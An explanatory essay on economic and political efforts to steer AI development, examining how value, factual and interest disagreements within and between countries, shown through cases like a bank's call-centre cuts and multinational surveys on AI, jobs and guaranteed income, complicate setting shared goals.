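# Value disagreement within and between countries as an obstacle to steering AI development

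## What does it mean to steer AI, and where do values enter?

Steering artificial intelligence (AI) means deliberately changing how fast it develops, what kinds of AI companies build, what people may do with it or who receives the gains, instead of leaving those outcomes to the market. In July 2026, more than 200 economists and AI researchers called for such steering in a public statement, which the Stanford Digital Economy Lab announced in *We Must Act Now* (2026). Steering requires a goal, and people differ over what they want from AI. Some would give up faster growth to protect jobs, and others would not. Governments also differ, and no single government controls the technology.

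The case for steering rests on the claim that AI has no fixed path. In *Integrating Ethical Values and Economic Value to Steer Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, the economist Anton Korinek (2019) argues that people decide what to invent and how to use it, and that it is fatalism to think otherwise. He adds that the first welfare theorem, the standard result in favour of markets, holds that a market distributes existing resources efficiently under idealised conditions. The theorem does not cover the choice of what to invent, so even a well-functioning market may reward the wrong inventions.

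Critics doubt that anyone can choose better. *AI: To Steer or Not To Steer*, an essay from the think tank Economic Innovation Group, notes that the inventor of the laser was still looking for medical uses for it in 1964. A government that discourages a job-destroying technology today may also block later inventions that would have built on it. The largest AI companies also know more than their regulators and may end up writing the rules to keep rivals out. The group would rather help the workers who lose their jobs. That is still steering in the broad sense, because it changes who receives the gains, so the group's objection is specifically to picking which technologies to favour.

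Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate in economics quoted in Axios's *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026), thinks AI is already heading in a bad direction. He thinks the pursuit of artificial general intelligence, meaning systems that outperform people at most paid work, amounts to a plan to displace workers. If he is right, leaving AI alone would favor that outcome over others.

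### Pace, direction, uses and gains

The most direct way to change the pace of AI is to limit the data centres that train and run it, which legislatures can do. *AI's Economic Reckoning* (Guggenheim, 2026) reported in July that the push for a data-centre moratorium was going mainstream among Democrats in the US House of Representatives.

Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026), in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, illustrate the direction of AI development with an airline choosing between AI tools for its aircraft mechanics. One tool watches through a camera on the technician's hard hat and gives instructions so detailed that an untrained person can follow them. Another analyses the mechanic's photographs and diagnostic data, suggests which tests to run and fills in the paperwork, but relies on the mechanic's training and judgement. Both keep the aircraft flying, but the first is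 labour-replacing AI, which lowers the demand for human work (here, the work of trained mechanics), while the second is closer to labour-complementing AI, which raises it.

Governments can influence this choice through research grants and purchasing. Acemoglu and colleagues note that US public insurance programmes pay 43 per cent of the country's health spending, which gives the state considerable influence over the AI that hospitals adopt. Central banks also influence the choice, though they set interest rates for other reasons. Klinova points out in *Governing AI to Advance Shared Prosperity* that low rates encourage automation by making it more attractive to invest in machines and software.

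The obvious way to control which uses of AI are permitted is to ban some of them, which legislatures can do. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, also mention giving injured people a right to sue, which lets courts make part of the decision. Some uses cross borders. To ban weapons that kill without human oversight, for example, states would have to agree on a treaty through an international body.

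The think tank Brookings describes proposals to distribute the gains from AI by taxing companies on their AI use, creating public wealth funds and spreading share ownership widely. Legislatures would have to pass the taxes, but a company could hand out shares on its own.

Economists often use "steering" more narrowly, for direction alone. *Steering Technological Progress* (Korinek and Stiglitz, 2026) uses the word this way and finds that steering brings larger benefits where safety nets work badly. Direction and distribution can therefore partly substitute for each other. A country that compensates displaced workers well has less reason to care which tools its companies build, at least if its people care only about income.

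### What real-time steering needs

Real-time steering means measuring AI's effects as they unfold and adjusting policy in response. It needs a target, a way to measure the effects, a policy tool, and an authority entitled to use that tool.

A target describes the outcome that the policy should bring about. In *The Macroeconomics of Artificial Intelligence*, Brynjolfsson and Unger (2023) say that good policy requires positive goals for what society wants from AI, as well as a list of harms to avoid, and enough flexibility to cope as the technology changes. Such goals are hard to write down. Acemoglu and colleagues define pro-worker technology as technology that makes human skills and expertise more valuable. The economist Joshua Gans shares their wish for better and more equal outcomes, but complains that after reading their paper he still does not know what pro-worker AI is.

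Measurement is needed because, as Klinova explains, the effect of a new AI tool on the demand for labour is very hard to predict. A company that cuts jobs may lower its prices, and its customers may spend the savings on something that creates jobs elsewhere. The same invention can also replace workers in one setting and help them in another. For example, a self-driving vehicle displaces drivers on ordinary roads but lets people reach places too dangerous for a human driver.

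Even after the fact, data on AI's effect on jobs can support different conclusions. *AI's effect on customer service headcount* (Gibson, 2026) reports a survey of 275 customer-service leaders by the research firm Gartner. Only 21 per cent said that their organisations had cut human agents because of AI. Those cuts averaged 16.7 per cent of the workforce, or about 3.5 per cent of agents across the sample if the organisations are of similar size. Yet *Press 1 For A Human* (ETV Bharat, 2026) cites figures from the workforce research firm Revelio Labs showing that call-centre employment worldwide has shrunk for eight quarters in a row.

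Both findings can be true, because Gartner asked managers about cuts they attributed to AI, whereas Revelio counted the fall in headcount from any cause. But a government that had promised to act once AI began to destroy call-centre jobs might act if it used Revelio's figures and wait if it used Gartner's. Better statistics would help, and the Economic Innovation Group argues that the United States already has most of the surveys and administrative records it needs, but would need to invest in expanding and combining them.

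The means to steer AI and the authority to do so are easy to confuse because legislatures usually have both. A central bank can make automation cheaper or more expensive by changing interest rates, but nobody has asked it to decide how much human work an economy should keep. If it raised rates to save call-centre jobs, people could fairly object that the decision was not its to make, even if they liked the result.

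### One bank's call centre

In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced it would cut 45 customer-service jobs after introducing a voice bot, an AI system that answers phone calls. According to the Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong*, the bank claimed the bot had reduced the number of calls. The union's members said calls were rising, and that the bank was offering overtime and telling team leaders to answer phones. The union took the dispute to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal. The following month the bank reversed the decision and apologised. In a statement in HRD's *CBA reverses AI-triggered employee layoffs*, it conceded that it had not considered all the relevant business factors and that the roles "were not redundant".

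Most of this dispute was about measurement. The bank had the power to make staff redundant, and used it on the basis of an assessment that turned out to be wrong. Call records could in principle show how many people were phoning, but not what the bank should have done if the bot really had reduced the calls. The bank's apology left that question open, because the bank admitted it was wrong about whether it needed the 45 people without accepting that it should keep people it does not need.

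The bank could have used AI to assist its agents instead. The Office Gurus, a call-centre company featured in TechTarget's *AI should remove friction, not agents, from contact centers*, says that AI shortened its average call by 45 seconds and let its agents handle 27 per cent more volume without extra staff. These figures are the company's own. But assisting staff does not guarantee their jobs. If the number of calls stays the same, a company with that productivity gain needs about 21 per cent fewer agents. Whether it cuts jobs, shortens hours or gives callers more time depends on what it is trying to achieve.

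So values enter when people choose the target. Given the same evidence, managers who want the lowest cost per call will choose differently from managers who want to keep experienced staff. A firm can also reverse its decision. The payments company Klarna began hiring human agents again in 2025 after its chief executive acknowledged that the company had gone too far in relying on a chatbot to cut costs, as IBTimes UK reports in *Firms That Replaced Human Workers With AI Are Now Having to Rehire*.

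Values also affect who people think should have the authority to decide, and records of call volumes are irrelevant to that question. The bank's managers made the original decision, the union contested it, and a tribunal was ready to hear the case. Someone who thinks owners may run a business as they see fit will want the managers to decide, while someone who thinks people should have a say in decisions that can cost them their livelihood will want the staff to have a vote, or even a veto.

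### Values, facts and interests

The bank's dispute mixed several kinds of disagreement, and they call for different remedies.

Value disagreement is disagreement about what is good, fair or worth giving up, and it would remain even if everyone agreed on the facts. Two people may agree that a voice bot will make banking slightly cheaper for millions of customers and put 45 people out of work, but disagree about whether the saving is worth the job losses. A commentary from AEI, an American think tank, raises a similar question about whole economies, which is how much productivity growth a society should want given how wrenching the disruption that comes with it can be. Forecasts can help people answer that question, but the answer also depends on their values.

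Factual disagreement is about what AI can do or will cause. Acemoglu and Korinek both want to steer AI, yet their projections of its economic effect differ 25-fold, according to AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy*. The projections differ because the two disagree about whether AI will overcome its current limitations and take on the complex work where most economic value lies. Evidence should narrow this gap over time.

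A conflict of interest arises when a policy benefits one group and harms another, so that they demand opposite things. Acemoglu and colleagues describe how this can distort a firm's choice of technology. Suppose, for illustration, that a product earns 100, of which workers receive 40 and shareholders 60, and that the workers earn more than they could elsewhere because the firm depends on their knowledge. If automation reduces the total to 95 and the workers' pay to 25, shareholders receive 70. They gain 10 even though the total is smaller. Workers and shareholders might agree on all these facts, and even on what a fair society looks like, and still want opposite decisions about automation.

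Actual disputes usually involve disagreements about both values and facts. Korinek observes that when economists and ethicists disagree about how far government should intervene in job losses, they differ both in their political preferences and in their beliefs about how well government works.

### Whose goals an AI system serves

Researchers who work on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend, often speak of "our" goals without saying whose they mean. Korinek and Balwit distinguish two kinds of alignment. A system has direct alignment if it pursues goals consistent with those of its operator, regardless of its effects on others. It has social alignment if it pursues goals consistent with those of society, taking into account the welfare of everyone it affects.

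They illustrate the difference with a man named Mark, who builds a recommendation system to keep people on a social network. It succeeds, but it also makes them more politically polarised. If Mark is dismayed because he never wanted this, the failure is one of direct alignment, since he gave the system too narrow a goal. If he finds out and carries on, the system is doing what its operator wants, and the failure is one of social alignment. The software and its effects are the same in both cases, so nobody could tell the two failures apart by inspecting the system alone.

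Making a system serve its operator can be technically hard, but there is no dispute over whose wishes count. Making it serve society also requires accounting for externalities, which are effects on people who neither agreed to them nor received compensation. Korinek and Balwit count job losses as an externality when AI displaces workers without creating enough new work and so pushes down wages. They say a system that creates a great deal of value but eliminates some jobs may still be well worth having if society would choose that balance. But that requires society to have a view, and people will weigh a lost job against a cheaper service differently.

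The answer can also depend on how many people's interests one counts. An AI system that wins customers from a competitor serves the staff and shareholders of the company that runs it, and harms those of the competitor. Most countries accept this because they value competition. Korinek and Balwit expect larger groups to agree on less, and humanity as a whole to agree on least. A society may agree that option A is better than both B and C but disagree on whether B is better than C. An AI system can respect the agreed part of the ranking, but somebody has to find a way to decide the rest.

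### Aggregating values and negotiating them

One way is to use an aggregation rule, a procedure such as a vote or a formula that turns many people's preferences into one choice. In the call centre example, a formula that adds up everyone's gains and losses would favour the voice bot whenever the savings exceed what the agents lose. A formula that considers only the person who ends up worst off would probably favour keeping the agents. People who dislike the result have to live with it, and they may reasonably ask who chose the formula.

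The other way is to negotiate. The parties keep their values and agree on terms that each can accept. A union might let a bank use its bot for routine calls in exchange for retraining and a promise of no forced redundancies. The bank would still care mainly about costs and the union about jobs, and neither would have to concede that the other was right. But negotiation works only if each side has something to offer or withhold. Staff whom the bank can quickly replace have little to bargain with, and the people phoning the bank may have no part in the negotiation.

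## How much do people disagree about AI within and between countries?

Countries differ most in what their people expect from AI, especially whether they think it will destroy jobs and whether they trust their government to regulate it. Basic values, such as the importance of tradition or personal freedom, vary more among people within a country than between the averages of different countries. A government looking for a goal its citizens share will therefore face plenty of disagreement at home before it talks to other governments.

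Few surveys ask about values directly. Most ask how people feel about AI or what they think it will do, and the answers mix values with expectations. Someone may worry about AI because she expects it to destroy many jobs, or because she minds a few lost jobs more than other people do.

### What people expect AI to do to jobs

In 2026, the Pew Research Center, a US research organisation, asked people in 37 countries how AI would affect the number of jobs in their own country over the next 20 years. In 34 of the countries, more people expected AI to reduce the number of jobs than to increase it. Pew surveyed 42,151 adults in the 36 countries other than the US between 8 February and 13 May, according to its report *What do young people around the world think about AI?* (2026). The US figures come from separate surveys of 5,119 adults in February and 3,488 in June.

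People in richer countries are generally more likely to expect AI to reduce the number of jobs, though Singapore is an exception. Pew found that a median of 55 per cent across 18 high-income countries expected fewer jobs, compared with 36 per cent across 18 middle-income countries. About seven in ten or more expected losses in Australia, South Korea and the United States, while the view was less common in Kenya, Nigeria and the Philippines.

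People who were unsure seem to account for only a small part of this gap. A median of 34 per cent in middle-income countries said they were not sure, against 22 per cent in high-income countries. If we leave them out, roughly 71 per cent of the rest in high-income countries expected fewer jobs, compared with 55 per cent in middle-income countries. The last two figures are rough because the medians for different answers can come from different countries.

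The answers may not contradict each other, because Pew asked people about their own countries. An Australian who expects AI to eliminate office jobs and a Kenyan who does not could both be right. They might also agree about how bad it is to lose a job.

Pew found a similar pattern when it asked whether AI would widen the gap between rich and poor. A median of 35 per cent in high-income countries thought it would, against 22 per cent in middle-income countries. Few people expected AI to narrow the gap, and in 29 countries the share was below 10 per cent. So the disagreement is mostly between people who expect AI to increase inequality and those who expect little change or do not know.

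### Why Gallup found more hope than worry

In September 2026 the polling company Gallup published a survey of 37 countries that seems to show the opposite. Gallup's *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) reports that optimism outweighed concern. Positive feelings were more common than negative ones in 34 of the countries (Cave, *Many countries are optimistic about AI, poll finds*). The exceptions were Egypt, Palestine and the United States (Crónica, *Estudio global revela optimismo hacia la IA*, 2026). On average, 72 per cent of respondents felt curious, happy or excited about AI, and 41 per cent felt worried, sad or angry. Gallup carried out the survey with Microsoft, which sells AI products.

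Both results can be true, mainly because the two organisations asked different questions. Pew asked people whether they were more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. A median of 37 per cent were more concerned and 41 per cent were equally concerned and excited. Gallup asked a separate yes-or-no question about each feeling. Its two averages add up to 113 per cent, so at least 13 per cent of respondents, on average, had both positive and negative feelings. Someone who is curious about AI but very worried about it counts as both positive and negative in Gallup's results, whereas Pew would probably record them as more concerned than excited.

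Gallup chose this format of separate questions after interviewing 48 people in Colombia, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom. According to Lau and Nugroho's *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI*, a draft question asked whether AI made people feel more hopeful or more worried, and many interviewees did not want to choose. One woman in India said she was 70 per cent hopeful and 30 per cent worried. A man in South Africa was proud of ChatGPT, which he called his company's 15th employee, but also feared that AI would kill people. Separate questions capture such mixed feelings, but they do not show which feeling is stronger.

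Gallup's results also depend on counting curiosity as a positive feeling. Its chief executive, Jon Clifton, told GZERO Media's *Why the world is more optimistic about AI than the US* that curiosity was the feeling people most often associated with AI. But people can be curious about something they expect to harm them. If Gallup had treated curiosity as neutral, positive feelings would probably have outnumbered negative ones by less.

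Gallup and Pew also differ in whose attitudes they measured. Gallup asked only people who had heard of AI, while Pew included people who had heard little or nothing about it. In Malawi, only 12 per cent of adults knew that AI existed, according to Crónica. In a sample of about 1,000 people, that leaves around 120 to describe their feelings, with a margin of error of about nine percentage points even if they were a random sample.

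Finally, people can expect AI to eliminate jobs without being mainly concerned about AI as a whole. Pew found that South Koreans were among the most likely to expect job losses and greater inequality, yet among the least likely to be mainly concerned about AI. In South Korea, 61 per cent were equally concerned and excited, and 21 per cent were mainly excited. Perhaps they expect large benefits in other areas, or believe displaced workers will find other work. They may also mind the losses less, which would be a difference in values, but the survey results do not show which of these explanations is correct.

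Even within one country, survey results can depend on the question asked. When Gallup and Bentley University asked Americans to weigh AI's harm against its good, 52 per cent said it did equal amounts of both, and only 9 per cent said it did more good than harm.

The Pew and Gallup surveys agree much more on which countries are most worried about AI than on how worried people are overall. The United States is one of the more worried countries in both surveys, and in Gallup's it tops a group of seven rich Western countries that express the most concern. Israel is among the most optimistic countries in Gallup's survey and is the only country in Pew's where more people are mainly excited than mainly concerned. The rankings are therefore more reliable than the overall level of hope or worry, which varies enough between surveys that a politician could find one to support the claim that the world's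 public is for AI, or the claim that it is against.

The polling company Ipsos found similarly mixed feelings in its AI Monitor, which surveyed 23,216 adults in 30 countries in March and April 2025. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that, across the 30 countries, 59 per cent agreed that AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, while 52 per cent agreed that such products made them nervous. At least 11 per cent must have agreed with both.

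### Rich countries that disagree with each other

People in Britain and Spain see AI very differently, and income cannot explain the difference. In August 2025 the polling company YouGov asked people in nine Western countries whether AI had so far had a positive or negative effect in 17 areas of life. The countries differed most on job security. YouGov's net score, the percentage who saw a positive effect minus the percentage who saw a negative one, was -56 in Britain, +6 in Italy and +10 in Spain.

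Yet most of that gap disappears when people are asked about the future. In all nine countries, including Italy and Spain, the most common answer was that AI would destroy more jobs than it created. The share who said so ranged from 45 to 66 per cent and was highest in Britain and Australia. Better employment data could in principle settle part of the disagreement between Britons and Spaniards about what AI has already done to job security, although AI may have affected the two countries differently.

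Most people in YouGov's survey did not expect to lose out personally. Between 67 and 80 per cent of workers in each country were not worried about AI's effect on their current job. Gallup found a similar difference between personal and national expectations. Among people who had heard of AI, majorities in 25 countries thought it would improve their daily lives, but majorities in only 18 countries thought it would be good for their country, according to *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026). Many people therefore seem to want protection for others, or for society as a whole, which a policy that only promised them a secure job would not address.

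The polling company Mandate also found a divide between English-speaking countries and continental Europe when it surveyed nearly 14,000 people in the United States, the United Kingdom and seven other European countries. According to an article in Social Europe, half of Americans and 46 per cent of Britons said AI was already having a negative effect on society, compared with 35 per cent of people in continental Europe. Up to 57 per cent of progressive voters in the United States and Britain said so, while similar voters in Hungary, Poland and Spain mostly gave positive or neutral answers.

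The article suggests that Europeans are less hostile to AI than Americans because they have not yet felt its harms. Europe has had fewer job losses that people attribute to AI, and less local opposition to data centres. About 63 per cent of Americans said a data centre next door would be bad news, and the share in the European countries was a third to a half as large. If this explanation is right, European opinion could move towards American opinion as the harms arrive, without any change in European values.

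It could also change because many Europeans have not made up their minds. Between 41 and 45 per cent of people in France, Germany, Hungary, Italy and Poland gave a neutral answer or said they did not know. Part of the contrast with the United States is that more Americans have formed an opinion.

### Political, age and expert divides

Divisions within a country can be almost as large as those between countries. Pew found that US liberals were 31 percentage points more likely than US conservatives to expect AI to increase inequality. The gap between the United States and Colombia was 33 points, with 46 per cent of adults in the United States and 13 per cent in Colombia expecting this.

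Few countries are as politically divided over AI as the United States. People on the left were more likely than those on the right to expect AI to increase inequality in only eight of the 28 countries where Pew measured political ideology. Age differences also vary by country. In the United States, 56 per cent of adults under 35 expected AI to widen the gap between rich and poor, compared with 38 per cent of those aged 50 and over. In Argentina, Chile, Hungary, Italy and Peru, older people were more likely than younger people to expect this.

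Women are often more pessimistic about AI than men. In 11 mostly high-income countries, they were more likely to expect AI to reduce the number of jobs, with a gap of 10 points in France. Mandate found that men were more positive about AI in all nine of its countries. The article in Social Europe suggests that women may be more negative because they are the main victims of faked sexual images and AI-assisted harassment. In that case, men and women could have the same values and still judge AI differently because it exposes them to different harms.

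In the United States, people who work on AI are much more optimistic about it than the public. The AI Index compares Pew surveys of 5,410 US adults and 1,013 US-based AI experts, conducted between August and October 2024. The experts had written papers or given talks for AI conferences and said their work related to AI. Of these experts, 73 per cent expected AI to have a positive effect on how people do their jobs, compared with 23 per cent of the public. On medical care, the figures were 84 and 44 per cent.

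Pew found that 64 per cent of the public and 39 per cent of experts expected AI to lead to fewer jobs. This 25-point gap is larger than the 19-point gap between the high-income and middle-income medians in Pew's 2026 survey. The experts may be better informed, but they also chose to work on AI, and many earn a living from it.

The public's greater worry about AI doesn't seem to come from expecting faster progress. The AI Index also reports on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which compares forecasts by AI experts and members of the public. When the two groups' forecasts of AI's capabilities differed, the public expected slower progress 71 per cent of the time. Ordinary Americans therefore seem to expect AI to be less capable than experts do, but to do more damage. Better information about the technology's capabilities might not reassure them, since they would learn that experts expect faster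 progress.

Americans agree on some questions about AI. Anthropic (2026), the company that develops the Claude AI models, surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans in late 2025. Job loss was the most common fear in every state, shared by 64 per cent of respondents. In a different survey that the AI Index cites, 41 per cent of Americans thought federal regulation of AI would not go far enough, while 27 per cent thought it would go too far. The first group was larger in every state, and party affiliation made little difference. However, more than a third of people in many states were unsure. It is also easier to agree on the need for more regulation than on what the rules should protect.

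### What the Moral Machine experiment found

The best-known attempt to compare moral values around the world to guide AI is the Moral Machine, a website that asks visitors how a self-driving car should behave when it cannot avoid killing someone. In each scenario, the car's brakes have failed, and the visitor chooses who survives by deciding whether it stays on course or swerves. The scenarios vary nine features, such as the number of lives at risk, their ages, whether they are humans or pets, and whether they are crossing the road legally.

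*The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad et al., 2018) analysed almost 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories about whom a self-driving car should spare in a crash. It estimated how much each feature, such as a character's age, raised the chance of being spared. The strongest preferences were for saving humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old.

They then grouped 130 countries, each with at least 100 respondents, by how similar their average answers were. One cluster contained North America and much of Europe. An eastern cluster included Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia and Pakistan, and a southern cluster consisted mostly of Latin American countries, plus France and some places with French influence. The preference for saving the young was much weaker in the eastern cluster than in the other two. People in the southern cluster preferred saving humans over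 pets, but less strongly than people in the other clusters.

Clustering makes these differences look sharper than they are, because it sorts countries into groups even when the differences between them are small. It also doesn't measure how much people within a country disagree. The participants weren't a random sample. They found the website themselves, and most were men in their twenties or thirties who had been to college. A student in Jakarta and a student in Toronto who both enjoy online moral puzzles may have more in common than the average Indonesian and the average Canadian do, so the experiment may understate the differences between countries.

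The format may also have created preferences that people would rather not act on. For example, visitors had to choose between a man and a woman, and could not ask the car to ignore sex. *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (Bigman and Gray, 2020) offered people the option of treating both sides equally and found that most preferred it. Gallup discovered a similar problem when it asked people to choose between hope and worry, because that question also left out a popular answer.

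Awad and colleagues (2020) later analysed answers from 70,000 people in 42 countries to three dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save several. In every country, people ranked the three sacrifices in the same order of acceptability, but the share who accepted each one varied considerably. So people in different countries may agree on which action is worse but disagree on whether to permit it, which is what a regulator has to decide.

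The experiment also measures only one kind of value. Respondents decided who should survive a crash, not how much economic growth they would give up to keep people in work. The clusters are therefore weak evidence about how countries would want to steer AI's effects on the economy.

### How much basic values vary

Psychologists measure basic values by asking people how important things like security, tradition, independence and helping others are in their lives. Researchers can then divide the variation in the answers into variation between countries, which is what would remain if everyone gave their country's average answer, and variation within countries, which is the rest.

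*Whence Differences in Value Priorities?* (Fischer and Schwartz, 2011) examined three large collections of survey answers about which values matter to people. One covered students and teachers in 67 countries, and the other two covered representative samples in 19 European countries and in 62 countries. The study found more agreement than disagreement between countries about which values matter most. People almost everywhere gave high importance to values connected with independence, close relationships and competence. The main exception was conformity, on which people tended to agree with others in their own country and differ from people elsewhere.

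*Does Country Equate with Culture?* (Taras, Steel and Kirkman, 2016) combined 558 studies of cultural values, such as individualism and respect for hierarchy, and found that about 80 per cent of the variation was within countries. It argued that occupation and social class may be better guides to a person's culture than nationality.

The remaining 20 per cent can still matter. Suppose scores on some value follow a bell curve with the same spread in each country, and 20 per cent of all variation lies between countries. Take two countries whose averages are one standard deviation above and below the typical country's, measured by the spread of country averages. If we picked one person at random from each, the person from the higher-scoring country would have the higher score about 76 per cent of the time, so nationality would be a useful but imperfect clue to someone's values.

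These estimates probably exaggerate the disagreement within countries. If two people with identical values interpret a question differently, or one of them answers carelessly, the difference in their answers counts as variation within their country. Averaging over many values also hides the ones on which countries differ widely.

*Worldwide divergence of values* (Jackson and Medvedev, 2024) studied surveys from 76 countries between 1981 and 2022 and found that national values had moved further apart. Values emphasising tolerance and self-expression diverged most, especially between rich Western countries and the rest of the world. International disputes about what AI systems may say on religion or sexuality are therefore likely to involve larger differences in values than disputes about whether AI should cure diseases.

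### Telling expectations from values

Opinions about AI can change quickly. According to Pew, the share of Swedes under 35 who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 24 to 45 per cent in a single year. In India, nervousness about AI products rose by 14 percentage points between 2024 and 2025, according to the AI Index. Basic values usually change slowly, so it is more likely that these people heard or experienced something new about AI than that they changed their minds about what is good or fair.

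Trust in government varies even more between countries than expectations about jobs do. In the Ipsos survey, 81 per cent of people in Singapore trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, compared with 31 per cent in the United States. Much of this gap probably reflects opinions about particular governments. Two people who want the same rules for AI may disagree about whether to let their government write them if only one of them has found it honest and competent. But some Americans may distrust regulation because of their values, such as a belief that the state should not interfere with companies.

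Countries differ little on some practical questions. Ipsos found that 79 per cent of people thought companies should have to disclose their use of AI, and the AI Index describes this view as common to all 30 countries. Disclosure is an easy rule to support because it leaves each person free to decide what to do with the information.

A survey by Ipsos and Google came closer to measuring values, because respondents had to choose between two priorities. Across 21 countries, 58 per cent prioritised advancing science, medicine and other fields through AI innovation, while 41 per cent prioritised protecting affected industries through regulation. The share who chose innovation ranged from 46 per cent in India to 71 per cent in Nigeria. Expectations still influence the answers, since someone who doubts that AI threatens any industry has little reason to prioritise protecting one.

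An estimate from the published percentages, counting every country equally, puts only about 3 per cent of this disagreement between countries and the other 97 per cent among people who live in the same country. Yet if each country decided by majority vote, Nigeria would put innovation first and India would put regulation first. Almost three in ten Nigerians and nearly half of Indians would have preferred the other country's choice.

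## Do people want AI to preserve work or to free them from it?

Most workers say they would leave their current job for a guaranteed income no higher than their salary. But in a different survey, when people choose between a society that guarantees jobs and one that guarantees incomes, more choose jobs. Both can be true, because people can dislike their own job and still want to live in a society where people work.

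What people count as a harm from AI depends on what they want from work. If a job is only a way to earn money, AI can take it over without hurting anyone, so long as the money keeps coming. But a worker whose job also provides purpose, company or standing loses something even on full pay. Countries already differ in how many jobs they expect AI to eliminate, and even people who agree on the number may disagree about whether the loss is bad.

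### What people value in their jobs

*What is Work For?* (Jacobs, 2026) reports a survey of 8,234 working-age adults in the United Kingdom, the United States, Denmark and India, which the polling organisation More in Common ran in June and July 2026. The AI developer Google DeepMind supported the survey, and Jacobs is affiliated with both Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford.

Workers rated the importance of different job features, and Jacobs sorted the workers into four types by what they rated highest. Transactional workers put pay and benefits first. Intrinsic workers care most about purpose, learning and contributing to society. Community-oriented workers care most about belonging and meeting people, and status-driven workers about social status or recognition.

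| Percentage of workers | Intrinsic | Transactional | Community | Status-driven | Would refuse 120% of salary to quit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 30 | 19 | 28 | 22 | 18 |
| India | 35 | 15 | 22 | 27 | 29 |
| United Kingdom | 34 | 32 | 24 | 10 | 16 |
| United States | 34 | 38 | 18 | 11 | 18 |
| All four | 33 | 26 | 23 | 17 | 20 |

The first four columns cover the 6,224 workers whom Jacobs could classify, and the last covers all 7,106 workers.

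About 74 per cent of the classified workers put something other than pay first, but this figure depends on how Jacobs handled ties. Nearly a third of these workers gave their top rating to two or three groups of features. Jacobs assigned each of them to the group for which such a high rating was rarest, which was often not pay. A nurse who considers both pay and purpose very important would count as intrinsic. The share who rated pay at least as highly as anything else could therefore be from 26 to 58 per cent.

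The mix of types varies little with income. Intrinsic workers make up 32 per cent of people in low-income households and 34 per cent of those in high-income households. They are somewhat more common among professionals (38 per cent) than among craft workers (33 per cent) or service and sales staff (31 per cent). A government that assumed only well-paid professionals would miss their work would overlook many others who would miss it too.

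The share of intrinsic workers also barely differs between countries. They differ more on pay, which twice as many Americans as Danes put first. This may reflect people's circumstances more than their values. The transactional score includes benefits such as health care, and many Americans get their health insurance through an employer, while Danes keep their health care if they lose their jobs. When Jacobs asked whether work was important to people's identity, the net score was higher in the United States (+62) than in Denmark or Britain (+52 each).

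India had the highest score, at +90, but the survey was online and 77 per cent of the Indian respondents had a degree. We cannot infer much from their answers about the views of farm labourers or construction workers.

### What it would take to make people quit

Jacobs also asked workers what guaranteed income would persuade them to leave their job. The offers started at 60 per cent of their current salary and rose in steps of ten percentage points to 120 per cent. Workers would keep benefits such as health care and pensions. Slightly more than half would leave for 80 per cent of their salary or less, and about three quarters would leave for 100 per cent or less. One in five refused even 120 per cent.

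At every level of household income, about a fifth of workers refused every offer. Intrinsic workers were the most likely to refuse, at 23 per cent, compared with 14 per cent of transactional workers. A worker's type helps only a little in predicting refusal, since most intrinsic workers would also leave for one of the sums offered. Nationality was at least as useful a predictor. In India, 23 per cent of transactional workers refused every offer, slightly more than the 20.5 per cent of intrinsic workers in the other three countries.

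Among people who accepted an offer, those under 30 wanted 73 per cent of their salary on average, and those aged 55 and over wanted 78 per cent. If some people refused because they expected pay rises that would soon make the offer look poor, young workers should have wanted more than older ones, since they have most of their careers ahead of them.

People willing to quit their job may still want to work. Jacobs separately asked people what they would do if they lost their job and received a basic income, and let them choose several activities. Among transactional workers, 79 per cent chose some form of leisure, while 57 per cent of intrinsic workers would volunteer or care for someone. Status-driven workers accepted the lowest offers to quit, yet 55 per cent of them would look for other paid work or start a business. For them, the income may be a way to pay the bills while they find something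 better.

All these choices were hypothetical. The offer was also guaranteed, which most jobs are not, so someone who fears that AI will take her job might prefer a secure 80 per cent of her salary to an insecure 100 per cent. People who thought AI was more likely to replace them did accept lower offers, but Jacobs cannot tell whether the fear caused this or whether pessimistic people ask for less anyway.

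### Guaranteed jobs or guaranteed income

A second survey asked about society as a whole. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Built on Shared Knowledge* reports on its eighth Global Dialogue, an online exercise run with the Windfall Trust and involving 1,041 people in 64 countries. Participants imagined a future in which AI handles most tasks and chose between a "Guaranteed Jobs Society", with shorter hours and better conditions, and a "Guaranteed Income Society", in which work is no longer central. Fifty-two per cent chose the jobs society and 39 per cent chose the income society.

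This sample does not represent the world's population. Participants joined through Prolific, an online service that recruits people for studies. They were mostly urban, 67 per cent were under 35, and 98 per cent encountered AI at least once a week. Their answers are therefore better evidence of how people reason about the choice than of how many would choose each option.

Participants in Africa, Asia, Europe and South America clearly preferred jobs, and those in North America did so more narrowly, by 47 to 41 per cent. People who were struggling financially also preferred jobs, though those who disliked their job split about evenly. Participants in richer regions tended to want less work rather than more money, while those in South Asia and sub-Saharan Africa leaned towards higher earnings.

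The jobs option probably drew more support because its wording promised shorter hours and better conditions. Someone exhausted by a 50-hour week could choose guaranteed jobs to work less. Only 27 per cent of participants said their current job met their own definition of a good job, although 67 per cent said it made a meaningful contribution to the world. This helps to reconcile the two surveys, since Jacobs asked people about leaving their current job and the Collective Intelligence Project offered them a better one.

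### Why the reasons divided people more than the choice

Participants explained their choices and voted on one another's explanations. Some who preferred jobs said work gave them purpose, and 60 per cent of participants agreed with one such statement. Others feared what people would do without work. Ten per cent of Buddhist participants and 75 per cent of participants in Indonesia agreed that a guaranteed income would breed laziness, corruption and decadence. Arguments for a guaranteed income, such as freedom and security, divided these groups less, though fewer people chose that option.

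The groups are small, since 1,041 people in 64 countries is only about 16 per country, and comparing the most extreme of many small groups exaggerates how far apart they are. But people might plausibly argue more about idleness than about purpose. A neighbour who would rather paint can believe someone who says that work gives her purpose, because she is talking about her own life, but if she says that free money makes people lazy, she is judging the neighbour.

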